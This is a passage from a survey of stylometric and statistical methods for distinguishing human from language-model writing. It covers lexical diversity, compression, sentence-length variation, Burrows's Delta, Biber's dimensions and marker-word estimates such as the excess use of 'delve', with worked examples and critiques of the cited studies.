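Some of the Hindi figures are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 averages 102 distinct words in texts of 148 words, which suggests a ratio near 0.69, yet its reported TTR is 0.52. Uneven text lengths would normally push the average TTR above 0.69. The Hindi results are therefore weak evidence that models have a poorer vocabulary in that language.

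Length also distorts comparisons between models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data (2026)* reports TTRs of 0.81 to 0.96 for Gemini in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, against 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o mini. The study attributes most of the difference in TTR to Gemini's much shorter answers. Across its whole output, GPT-4o mini used about three and a half times as many distinct words as Gemini.

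A result from German is harder to explain by text length. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children? (2025)* compares children's picture descriptions with two sets of model-written imitations. The children's collection had more distinct words and a higher logarithmic version of TTR than either set. One set averaged 83 words per text against the children's 111, which should have raised its ratio. Non-English evidence is scarce, as 40 of the 44 studies in the survey used English and no other language appears in more than two.

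### Who the people are and what they are writing

The result of a comparison also depends on which human texts are used. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025), in *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, compared 800 letters about computers that students had written to a newspaper with 800 written by Nous-Hermes-Llama2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Words outside the 1,000 most frequent in the data made up 10.4% of the human letters and 4.4% of the machine ones. A classifier using only each letter's share of these words was right 83.5% of the time.

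Misspellings explain part of the students' apparent richness, because a program that counts types treats each new misspelling as a new word. In one letter, which begins "I aegre waf the evansmant ov tnachnololage", 57.6% of the words were uncommon. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii checked 20 letters, found errors in all of them, and concluded that errors contribute to the difference but are not decisive. In 17 of the 20, errors made up no more than 4% of the words. But the gap is six percentage points, so an error rate of 3% could account for half of it.

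The difference almost vanished in the study's second dataset, which contained 1,000 school and university essays from the Ghostbuster collection and 1,000 that ChatGPT wrote to matching prompts. Uncommon words made up 30.4% of the human essays and 29.0% of the machine ones, and the same classifier was right 51.3% of the time, which is close to guessing. The generator, the essay topics and the students all differed from those in the first dataset, so the study doesn't show which change mattered most.

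The benchmarks are also hard to compare because they use different human texts and different generators. PAN's human texts come largely from fiction and from writers whom researchers had asked to disguise their style, whereas COLING's come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. The results therefore don't establish that machines have richer vocabularies than novelists and poorer ones than encyclopedists.

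Genre doesn't fully explain the older results either. Kendro and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower diversity in machine-written poetry and academic articles, and mixed results for essays and answers to English proficiency tests. Their own results, from proficiency-test essays, all showed higher diversity in the machine text. Genre probably matters, but separating its effect would require testing the same models and comparable people across several genres.

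### One text or a whole collection

Some of the studies appear to contradict each other only because they counted different things. For example, a writer can use many different words within each text and still use much the same words in every text.

Suppose a model writes ten essays of 250 words. Each contains 150 types, of which 120 appear in all ten essays and 30 appear only in that one. Ten people also write ten 250-word essays, each with 130 types, of which 70 appear in all ten and 60 only in that one. Each of the model's essays is more diverse, with a TTR of 0.60 against 0.52, but the model's collection has fewer types overall, with 120 + 10 × 30 = 420 against 70 + 10 × 60 = 670 in the human collection.

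Several studies that find a richer vocabulary in human text calculate the type-token ratio (TTR) across whole collections. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text (2026)* reports a higher TTR for human text in collections of about eight million words, both for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. The curves for single words look very similar, and the difference grows with longer sequences, so it reflects repeated phrases more than vocabulary.

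*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory (2025)* found that people used roughly twice as many different dictionary entries in news writing as any single model did. When the researchers sampled from the pooled output of all their models, the machine vocabulary was larger than the human one, evidently because each model had its own habits. Human news writing already comes from many authors, so comparing it with a single model favors the human text.

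Measures may also disagree because of word choice. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models? (2025)* reports that models vary their wording more than people do within the 2,000 most common words, preferring "situated" and "characterized" to "biggest" and "say", but use rare words such as "noncoding" and "catalyzes" more sparingly. Varied use of common words raises a score like MATTR, which depends on how soon words recur, while avoiding specialised terms limits the number of types in a large collection.

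The choice of measure can also change how models rank. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models (2026)*, ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had lower lexical diversity than Gemini 2.5 and fewer words that occurred only once. Yet both were less repetitive than Gemini 2.5 by Yule's K and Simpson's index.

A teacher trying to decide who wrote a single essay can measure only the vocabulary diversity within that essay. Even if a million essays by one model share a narrow vocabulary, that gives the teacher no reason to expect a low diversity score for any one of them.

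### Older and newer models

The remaining explanation is that models have changed, and some comparisons that hold the task constant support it. Kendro and colleagues cite Wen and Laporte (2025), who compared accounts of personal experiences by people and by two ChatGPT models. ChatGPT-3.5 was less lexically diverse than the human writers, while ChatGPT-4 was more diverse. In the essays Kendro and colleagues studied, the two newest models scored well above the two older ones.

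*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) covers more models, but older ones. It analyses English texts by eleven models, including GPT-2, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, in eight genres ranging from abstracts and recipes to poetry and Reddit posts. The human texts had an average TTR of 0.64. When the models sampled words according to their probabilities, with no penalty for repetition, their averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. Seven models averaged below the human texts, one matched them and three averaged higher. Two of those three, GPT-3 and the chat version of MPT, wrote texts only about half as long as the human ones, which raises TTR. The third, GPT-4, averaged 0.65 with texts of nearly human length.

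Settings affected the type-token ratio (TTR) more than the choice of model did. GPT-2 had a TTR of 0.10 when it always picked the most probable word, because it got stuck repeating itself. MPT had a TTR of 1.00 with a penalty on repeated words. Its texts of about 200 words contained almost no repetition, which no ordinary English prose achieves. The average across all 34 combinations of model and settings was 0.65, almost exactly the human figure. Many individual combinations were also close to that figure, but the very low and very high scores cancel out in the average.

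Differences between model generations can't fully explain the conflicting results, because studies of ChatGPT-3.5, or close versions of it, have found both higher and lower lexical diversity than in human writing. In the essays Kendro and colleagues studied, ChatGPT-3.5 scored about 1.5 human standard deviations above people, while Wen and Laporte found it less diverse than people.

The trend may not be steadily upward either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse? (2026)* finds a greater diversity of "lexical types" in news text by models from 2023 than in news text by people or by models from 2025. But the study uses "lexical type" to mean a grammatical class, such as a kind of noun, rather than a distinct word. A text could use many classes but few distinct words, so the result does not directly contradict the others.

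In the most recent broad comparison, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), every model had a higher MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, than human writing in every genre, across 72 comparisons. The study collected 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages from 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Roongta and colleagues had intended to treat low lexical diversity as a symptom of repetitive AI writing, but dropped the measure because of this result.

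The results are impressively consistent, but the human writers were not answering the same prompts as the models. Their texts were emails by Enron employees, blog posts, tweets and chat messages among software developers, all written before ChatGPT. Casual writing like this may repeat words more than a careful reply to a detailed request. The tweets and chat messages also average only about 14 words, too few for MTLD to work on a single message, so the results for emails and essays deserve more weight.

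El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, provide indirect support for a stable difference. They trained classifiers on 284 features of text from 30 models in ten genres. Lexical richness was the only group of features whose removal consistently worsened results on unfamiliar families of models. Their linear classifier gives each feature one fixed weight, so a measure that was sometimes higher in machine text and sometimes lower should have been of little use. But each weight also depends on the other features, including text length, so vocabulary could separate human from machine text after adjusting for those features even if the raw averages did not.

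The better-controlled measurements suggest that individual English texts by recent assistants have a more diverse vocabulary than human texts. The evidence for lower diversity comes mostly from older models, whole collections of texts, or plain TTR computed on texts of unequal length. Higher diversity is therefore a reasonable working conclusion for models like those in *SlopBench*, but it can't be assumed for all machine text.

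The research also lags behind the models. Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2025 study includes no models newer than 2023. Two of the 2026 sources also use older models. The benchmarks in Pudasaini and colleagues' table date from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the newest models in the Hindi data are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kendro and colleagues gave people and models the same task, but their newest models date from early 2025. Roongta and colleagues tested models from 2026, but without human answers to the same prompts. None of these studies combines current models, matched prompts and equal text lengths.

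## Other counted signals: word entropy, sentence variation, function words and punctuation

Other features of a text may separate human from machine writing more consistently than lexical diversity does. Pudasaini and colleagues' study allows a quick check, because it reports averages for the same signals in each of its three benchmarks. The table gives eight of these signals, with the human average first. The study counts punctuation marks and grammatical errors per text, but the machine texts are shorter, so the table converts both counts to rates per 100 words.

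| Signal | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster | Machine text scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | 5.05 / 5.03 | 5.90 / 5.95 | 6.75 / 6.76 | no consistent direction |
| Share of types used once | 0.681 / 0.722 | 0.477 / 0.461 | 0.353 / 0.355 | no consistent direction |
| Compression ratio | 0.489 / 0.482 | 0.591 / 0.542 | 0.485 / 0.463 | lower |
| Sentence-length variation, in words | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 | lower |
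| Punctuation marks per 100 words | 19.0 / 16.8 | 17.8 / 16.2 | 18.5 / 15.6 | lower |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 64.3 / 43.3 | 78.2 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 69.8 | lower (harder to read) |
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 2.02 / 1.11 | 2.06 / 1.88 | 0.98 / 0.92 | lower |
| Part-of-speech diversity | 2.32 / 2.19 | 11.99 / 11.97 | 13.09 / 12.67 | lower |

Six of the eight signals keep the same direction in all three benchmarks. This is only modest evidence for any one of them, since a signal unrelated to authorship would do the same one time in four. The study also gives no standard deviations for these averages, so they don't show how much the two groups overlap.

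### Word entropy and words used once

Word entropy, or how evenly tokens spread over types, depends on p(w), the share of tokens that belong to type w. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

"Never say never again" has four tokens and three types. "Never" has a share of 1/2, and "say" and "again" have 1/4 each, so

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) = 1.5 bits

Four different words would give 2 bits, and one word repeated four times would give 0.

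Machine text could plausibly have lower or higher word entropy than human text. A generator that favours probable words should overuse common ones, which lowers entropy. But a model that writes dense prose full of nouns uses "the" and "of" less often, leaving more room for words that occur only once or twice, which raises entropy.

Entropy also depends on length, but unlike TTR it tends to rise as texts get longer, because a text of N words can reach at most log₂ N bits. The machine texts have slightly higher entropy in two of the three benchmarks, even though they are shorter. At equal length, this difference would probably be larger, and the tiny deficit in PAN might disappear. That would bring the benchmarks closer to Shan and colleagues' result, in which machine text averaged one standard deviation higher.

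Part of that standard deviation may come from punctuation. Shan and colleagues count each comma and full stop as a token when they calculate entropy and TTR. If their machine texts contain less punctuation, as the benchmark texts do, having fewer repeated commas would by itself raise both scores.

Entropy values from different benchmarks are not comparable either. PAN's texts have the most distinct words but the lowest entropy, which suggests that the PAN figures use natural logarithms and the others use base 2.

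Words that occur only once in a text are hapax legomena, and the hapax ratio is their share of all types. In "Never say never again" it is 2/3. The ratio is higher for machine text than for human text in PAN, lower in COLING and almost equal in Ghostbuster. These benchmarks therefore don't support a general rule that rare words are scarcer in machine text, as they might be if generators avoid improbable choices.

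### Compression

A compression program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition. A file of 3,000 bytes that shrinks to 1,500 bytes has a ratio of 0.5.

Shuffling the words of an essay leaves its word entropy unchanged but makes it compress less well, because shuffling breaks up repeated phrases. Compression can therefore expose machine-written text that has a varied vocabulary but repeats the same phrases.

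*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared human continuations of a text with continuations by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3.1. The main comparison used only texts of 466 to 489 words. Word entropy was similar in the two groups, but the machine texts compressed further. The GPT texts did so despite fairly high lexical diversity. When the researchers added one sentence at a time, the compression ratio of the human texts levelled off, while that of the machine texts kept falling after about 20 sentences.

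In the benchmarks, too, machine texts compress better than human texts, even though the human texts are longer and longer texts usually compress better. Machine texts also repeat a larger share of their two-word sequences in all three benchmarks, but the gap is wide only in COLING (6.5% against 4.5%). This matches the finding in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* that human and machine text differ more in repeated phrases than in single words.

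Short texts contain few repeated patterns to compress. Hadad and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before 2018 with posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The machine posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones, the opposite of the earlier result, and the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. The result may also reflect prompts that ask the agents for casual conversation.

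A study compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Grokipedia, where the model Grok rewrites and expands the text. The two groups could be told apart only at around 50 sentences. The Grokipedia pages had higher word entropy but were still more compressible.

Typography can affect the compression ratio because Hadad and colleagues compressed the raw bytes, and in the usual encoding a curly quotation mark takes three bytes where a straight one takes one. How closely a model resembles people also depends on the signal. On Hadad and colleagues' measures, the instruction-tuned Llama models were closer to people than the base models were, whereas base models have mostly been closer on detectors and other style measurements.

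### Sentence length and the two meanings of "burstiness"

Sentence-length variation is the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. Sentences of 5, 10 and 30 words have the same average length as sentences of 14, 15 and 16 words, but the standard deviation is 10.8 for the first set and 0.8 for the second. The training that gives AI assistants their polished style may discourage fragments and sprawling sentences.

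Sentence length varies less in machine text than in human text in all three benchmarks. The gap between the longest and shortest sentence is also smaller, at 35 words for machine text against 57 for human text in PAN, and 25 against about 30 in the other two. Text length is less of a problem for the standard deviation of sentence length than for TTR, because it doesn't steadily rise or fall as sentences are added.

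The size of the difference depends heavily on the material. In PAN, where many of the human texts are fiction, the human standard deviation is six words higher. Fiction often mixes one-word lines of dialogue with long narration. In COLING, the difference is one word. Some of the human variation may also come from missing full stops, since a program that splits text into sentences will treat an unpunctuated paragraph as one sentence.

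People who write about AI detection often call this unevenness "burstiness". They may mean variation in sentence length, or variation in how predictable each sentence is to a language model. Shan and colleagues use the same word for something else, the variation in how often a text uses each of its words:

burstiness = σ(f) / μ(f)

where f is the list of word counts, σ its standard deviation and μ its mean. For "Never say never again" the counts are 2, 1 and 1, so burstiness is 0.47 / 1.33, or 0.35. A text that relies heavily on a few words scores high, whatever the rhythm of its sentences.

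The two quantities can point in opposite directions, so the claim that machine text is "less bursty" is unclear unless the term is defined. Low variation between sentences suggests a machine in all three benchmarks. But when Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on 14 features, leaving out one model or genre at a time, higher word-frequency burstiness made a prediction of machine authorship more likely in all 13 versions. That effect is measured with the other features, including entropy, held constant, so it doesn't prove that machine text has higher burstiness on average.

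### Punctuation, readability and errors

Machine text has about 9% to 16% fewer punctuation marks per word in the three benchmarks. Dialogue could explain some of the difference, because it needs quotation marks and extra commas, and two of the benchmarks include fiction or creative writing.

A total punctuation count also hides differences in how often each mark is used. Shan and colleagues count the 32 punctuation characters in basic ASCII, which include the hyphen and straight quotation marks but not the em dash or curly quotation marks. A model could therefore use many em dashes without raising its score. Such habits can also disappear with a new release. GPT-5.4, for example, uses far fewer em dashes than earlier OpenAI models.

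Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. Flesch Reading Ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

and a higher score means an easier text. Machine text scores 21 points lower than human text in PAN, 6 lower in COLING and 12 lower in Ghostbuster. If sentence length were the same, a gap of 21 points would correspond to one extra syllable in every four words.

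Word length seems to be a large part of the explanation. Dividing the number of characters, including spaces and punctuation, by the number of words gives 5.7 for human text and 6.2 for machine text in PAN, 5.9 and 6.1 in COLING, and 6.0 and 6.5 in Ghostbuster.

Shan and colleagues found readability less dependable. The weights their classifiers gave to readability and sentence measures sometimes reversed when the researchers left out a model or genre. This is compatible with the benchmark averages because the classifiers also used the share of long words as a separate feature, so the readability scores could add only what that feature missed.

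Human text may contain more grammatical errors than machine text, but the difference can be small. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes machine text as grammatically more standardised and lacking the irregularities that help analysts identify individual writers. Pudasaini and colleagues counted errors with LanguageTool, a grammar checker. Human text had nearly twice as many per 100 words in PAN, but only about 9% more in COLING and 7% more in Ghostbuster.

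Those differences are small enough for the checker's false alarms to matter, since it can flag dialect, unusual names and deliberate fragments as errors. The absence of errors is also weak evidence of a machine, because careful writers and spelling checkers remove them. Models can also make errors on request. One prompt in Shan and colleagues' data asks for an answer in the voice of a ten-year-old who "may make grammatical or factual mistakes".

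### Parts of speech

A program measures part-of-speech variety by labeling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, then calculating the entropy of the labels. A text that relies on a few kinds of word scores low. Machine text scores low in all three benchmarks, but the figures for COLING and Ghostbuster can't be entropies in bits. A value of 12 would require about 4,000 equally common parts of speech, and tagging programs use a few dozen at most. The figures look more like counts of the different labels in each text, which would tend to be lower in shorter texts.

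The number of distinct part-of-speech sequences, such as article, adjective, noun, verb, also depends on text length. Machine texts in PAN have 25% fewer distinct four-label sequences than human texts but are only 17% shorter. In COLING and Ghostbuster, machine texts also have fewer distinct sequences, but the percentage difference is no larger than the difference in length, so length could explain all of it.

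The parts of speech a text uses are more informative. Nouns and numerals make up a larger share of machine text than of human text in all three benchmarks, though the difference is much larger in PAN (26% against 21%) than in COLING (26.3% against 25.7%). Pronouns make up a smaller share in all three. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found more nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment" from "commit") and more present participial clauses, which use "-ing" verb forms, in machine text.

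### Function words

A noun-heavy style should leave less room for function words. The share of stopwords, a standard list of mostly function words, is lower in machine text than in human text in PAN (42% against 47%) and Ghostbuster (40% against 44%), but slightly higher in COLING. Opposite changes in different words may offset each other in the total, so stylometrists usually compare each word's rate separately.

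In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the rates of 27 function words in human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts. They collected 50 college essays and the openings of 50 Wikipedia articles, and had ChatGPT write on the same topics. They then used principal component analysis, which combines words whose rates rise and fall together into a few dimensions. On the main dimension, human texts used words like "not", "that", "be" and "this" more often, while ChatGPT used more "and", often to join nouns or adjectives.

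Among the 50 most frequent words in ChatGPT's texts, 18 were content words, such as "ethical" and "challenges". The top 50 in the human texts included only two, "people" and "other".

Genre complicates this signal, because both kinds of ChatGPT text were closer to the human Wikipedia articles than to the human essays. A student who writes in a formal, encyclopedic way might therefore look like ChatGPT. The human essays and articles also differed clearly from each other. ChatGPT's differed much less, and with one set of prompts they had no detectable difference on the main dimension. The study covers a single model from 2023, so it can't show whether current models adapt better to genre.

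### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, combines the rates of many common words into one distance between two texts. The analyst first lists the most frequent words in the whole collection, often 100 or more, and measures each word's rate in every text. Each rate then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the collection's average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

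Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where n is the number of words on the list. Here is an invented example with three words and rates per 1,000 words.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | z-score, A | z-score, B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 55 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 | 35 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| not | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

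Delta is (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 3, or 1.83. Without z-scores, the difference of 15 in "the" would outweigh the difference of 4 in "not", although the difference in "not" is larger relative to that word's usual variation.

To attribute a text, the analyst measures its distance from each candidate's average profile and picks the nearest, even if none of the candidates wrote it. Suddaby and Ross also drop pronouns and any word that appears in too few texts, to reduce the influence of subject matter. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, uses Delta more cautiously, to describe how far writing in one year is from writing in another.

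O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, used Delta to compare short stories about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. Crowdworkers wrote 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. O'Sullivan grouped the stories by their Delta distances, calculated from the 100 most frequent words. Each model's stories clustered tightly, GPT-4's most of all, while the human stories spread more widely. A few GPT-3.5 stories fell among the human ones.

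O'Sullivan reports no error rate, so it is hard to say how well the method would classify a new story. The prompts asked people for only 150 to 500 words. A word that occurs 3 times per 1,000 words would appear less than once on average in a 300-word story, so many of the 100 rates are mostly noise. There were also only two prompts, closely related, so some of the most frequent words may come from the plot.

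The finding that machine text is more uniform also has an exception. In Dentella and colleagues' function-word analysis, ChatGPT's essays varied less than the students' on the first dimension but more on the second.

Small changes to Delta can matter a lot. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) compared three sets of real Russian diaries with eight sets of imitations, some of them from fine-tuned models. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping.

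| Version of Delta | Features | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Classic (mean absolute difference) | 1,000 most frequent words | 0.53 |
| Cosine (angle between the two profiles) | 1,000 most frequent words | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 1,000 most frequent three-word sequences | 0.70 |

The researchers compared several versions on the same diaries, which gave the best one an advantage. Mosteller and Wallace warned about this regression effect. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya also tested the best version on a second Russian dataset, where it separated people from 13 models. But they merged all the human texts into one data point, so the test provides little evidence of how often the method would misjudge an individual writer. The diary results also come from samples of up to 6,000 tokens, not single entries.

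Common words also worked well in a larger study of French fiction, though with a different distance measure. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, took 744 extracts from twentieth-century novels and had five models retell each one from a summary, in its author's style. They classified each text by its five nearest neighbours, using the 100 most frequent words, and told human from machine text correctly 96.9% of the time. Calling every text machine-written would have been right 81% of the time, because the collection contains 3,255 machine texts. Each novel supplied about ten extracts, so a human extract's neighbours could include others from the same book.

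Adding rarer words reduced the accuracy of telling human from machine writing to 88.8% at 5,000 words, but raised the accuracy of naming the novelist, real or imitated, from 37% to 87%. Evidently, most of the difference between people and models was in the common words, while the rarer ones reflected each novelist's subjects and vocabulary.

The models also differed from each other. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compares word frequencies in 10,000-word samples from twelve models, argues that each has its own style, like an individual speaker's idiolect. If so, a Delta profile built from one model may fit another poorly.

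### Biber's multidimensional analysis

Delta measures how far apart two texts are but doesn't describe the difference in terms a reader would recognise. Multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber developed in 1988, is meant to provide such a description. Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and used factor analysis to find groups of features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories, so they contribute to a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative. The full model has six dimensions, and a text gets a score on each.

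*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* applied this method to 16 models. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, asked the chat models to continue in the same style, and compared the result with what the author had written next. In English, most models wrote in a less involved, conversational style and a more informational one than the human authors. They also used more explicit references and fewer that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "yesterday", and their style was less abstract. They stayed close to the human texts on the narrative dimension.

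The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent, and it fits Dentella and colleagues' findings. ChatGPT used more nominalizations and more phrases joined by "and", which raise a text's score for explicit reference in Biber's model, and fewer adverbs, which lower it. It also avoided passives, which are a large part of abstract style in the same model.

The size of the shifts depended on genre. In the benchmark's comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, the chat version shifted fiction a long way on the first two dimensions but barely shifted press and academic writing. A signal of this kind would be easier to see in a short story than in a research report, because the report is already close to the model's usual style.

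The shifts looked much larger in Czech, for which the researchers used a separate model with 137 features and eight dimensions. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was a distance of almost 40 from the human texts, about as far as the worst models in English. A plausible reason is that models are trained on much less Czech than English. But the benchmark divides each shift by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, and then combines eight dimensions for Czech and six for English. The distances are therefore not on the same scale, and the real gap between the languages could be smaller or larger than the difference in scores.

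## Words that language models overuse

Marker words are words that language models use much more often than people do. The best known is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that its frequency in scientific abstracts rose from 0.58 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 8.50 in 2024. That is almost a fifteenfold increase, but even in 2024 the word appeared only about once in every 120,000 words. A marker word can therefore show a clear change across a large collection of texts even though almost none of them contain it.

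### Excess vocabulary

Word use changes for many reasons, so researchers first need to estimate how common a word would have been without language models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed an idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once, and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024:

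e = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

where e is the expected share in 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which makes the excess smaller.

Suppose 2.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022. If that trend continued, the expected share (e) for 2024 would be 2.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.6%. If the actual share (p) is 4.0%, the gap (p − e) is 1.4 percentage points and the ratio (p / e) is 1.5. The ratio highlights rare words, such as "delves" (28.0) and "underscores" (13.8), while the gap highlights common ones, such as "potential" (5.2 points) and "findings" (4.1 points).

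Kobak and colleagues found 454 words that appeared much more often than expected in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Almost all the 2021 words related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 379 of the words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and nothing else has changed how people use the word, then models must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several such words raises this minimum, because an assisted abstract may contain one and not another. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged these and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.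 The figure was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for South Korea, but native English speakers may use models just as often and be better at deleting the overused words.

The gap understates use because some of the assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this by dividing the gap by the share of texts in which the word was not expected:

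assisted share ≥ (p − e) / (1 − e)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%. Dividing this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a corrected minimum of 25% for model use. Holzwarth and colleagues combined many words and estimated that 68% of biomedical abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of model use that month.

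The figure for full papers is less secure. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) applied the same method to full astronomy papers from 2025. Marker words gave an assisted share of 47%, but ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "observed", gave 51%. The median paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Growth in length could also inflate the 89%. It should matter much less for abstracts, or for the random 255-word passages that Holzwarth and colleagues took from Discussion sections, which also gave 68%.

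Saad and Ting instead counted markers in proportion to length and calibrated their model on 392 papers whose authors disclosed using AI. They estimated that 54% of the 2025 papers had some AI assistance, mostly with editing, but the estimate rises to about 80% if human use of the marker words stopped growing in 2020. Nobody can observe how people would have written without language models, so the choice of assumption is partly a matter of judgement.

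### Estimating a share without labelling any text

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, took a different approach, which requires samples of machine text. They treated a collection as a mixture of two sources:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P gives the probability of each possible text under human authorship, Q gives its probability under machine authorship, and α is the machine share. The program tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximises

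L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the i-th text.

With a single marker word, the calculation is short. Suppose the word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences, and a collection of 1,000 sentences contains it in 20, or 2%. The best estimate of α solves

0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.11 × α = 0.02

so α is 0.1, and about 100 of the sentences are machine-written. Yet the word does not show which ones. Of the 20 sentences that contain it, about 9 come from people (1% of 900) and 11 from the machine (11% of 100). The other 89 machine sentences don't contain it at all. The estimate of the share can be accurate because the errors in the two directions balance out over the collection, but they don't balance out for the writer of one sentence.

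Liang and colleagues applied the method to peer reviews for AI conferences, using sentences as the unit and all non-technical adjectives as the vocabulary. They estimated P from reviews written before ChatGPT and Q from reviews that a model wrote when given the same instructions. On test mixtures with a known machine share, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. Labelling texts one by one and counting the labels was less accurate, with the best detector off by up to 6.2 points on the kind of reviews used for training.

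In reviews for conferences held after ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of substantially machine-modified sentences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%. At ICLR, one of these conferences, the estimate rose from 1.6% to 10.6% in a year. The 1.6% comes from reviews written before ChatGPT, so it indicates the size of the method's error. Reviews for *Nature* journals showed no significant increase.

The main weakness is that Q depends on which model the researchers choose and how they prompt it. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that used this kind of method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and produced estimates of 35% and 18%. The excess vocabulary method avoids this problem because it needs no machine samples, but it depends more heavily on the projected human trend.

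### What a marker word says about one text

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation in machine text divided by its probability in human text. A ratio of 1 means the observation supports neither machine nor human authorship over the other.

Earlier research cited in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* found that two GPT-4o models used words such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did. Suppose people use such a word once per million words and a model uses it 100 times per million. If the occurrences are scattered at random, the word appears in 0.05% of 500-word essays written by people and 4.9% of those written by the model.

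The first two rows of the table give the resulting likelihood ratios. The other two rows use real rates from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which counted 33 English marker words. These words occurred 5.7 times per 10,000 words in abstracts from 2018 to 2022 and 58.5 times in abstracts written by models. The calculation assumes a 200-word abstract.

| Observation | Human texts | Machine texts | Likelihood ratio |
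|---|---|---|---|
| The rare word is present | 0.05% | 4.9% | 98 |
| The rare word is absent | 99.95% | 95.1% | 0.95 |
| At least one of 33 markers is present | 10.8% | 69.0% | 6.4 |
| None of the 33 markers is present | 89.2% | 31.0% | 0.35 |

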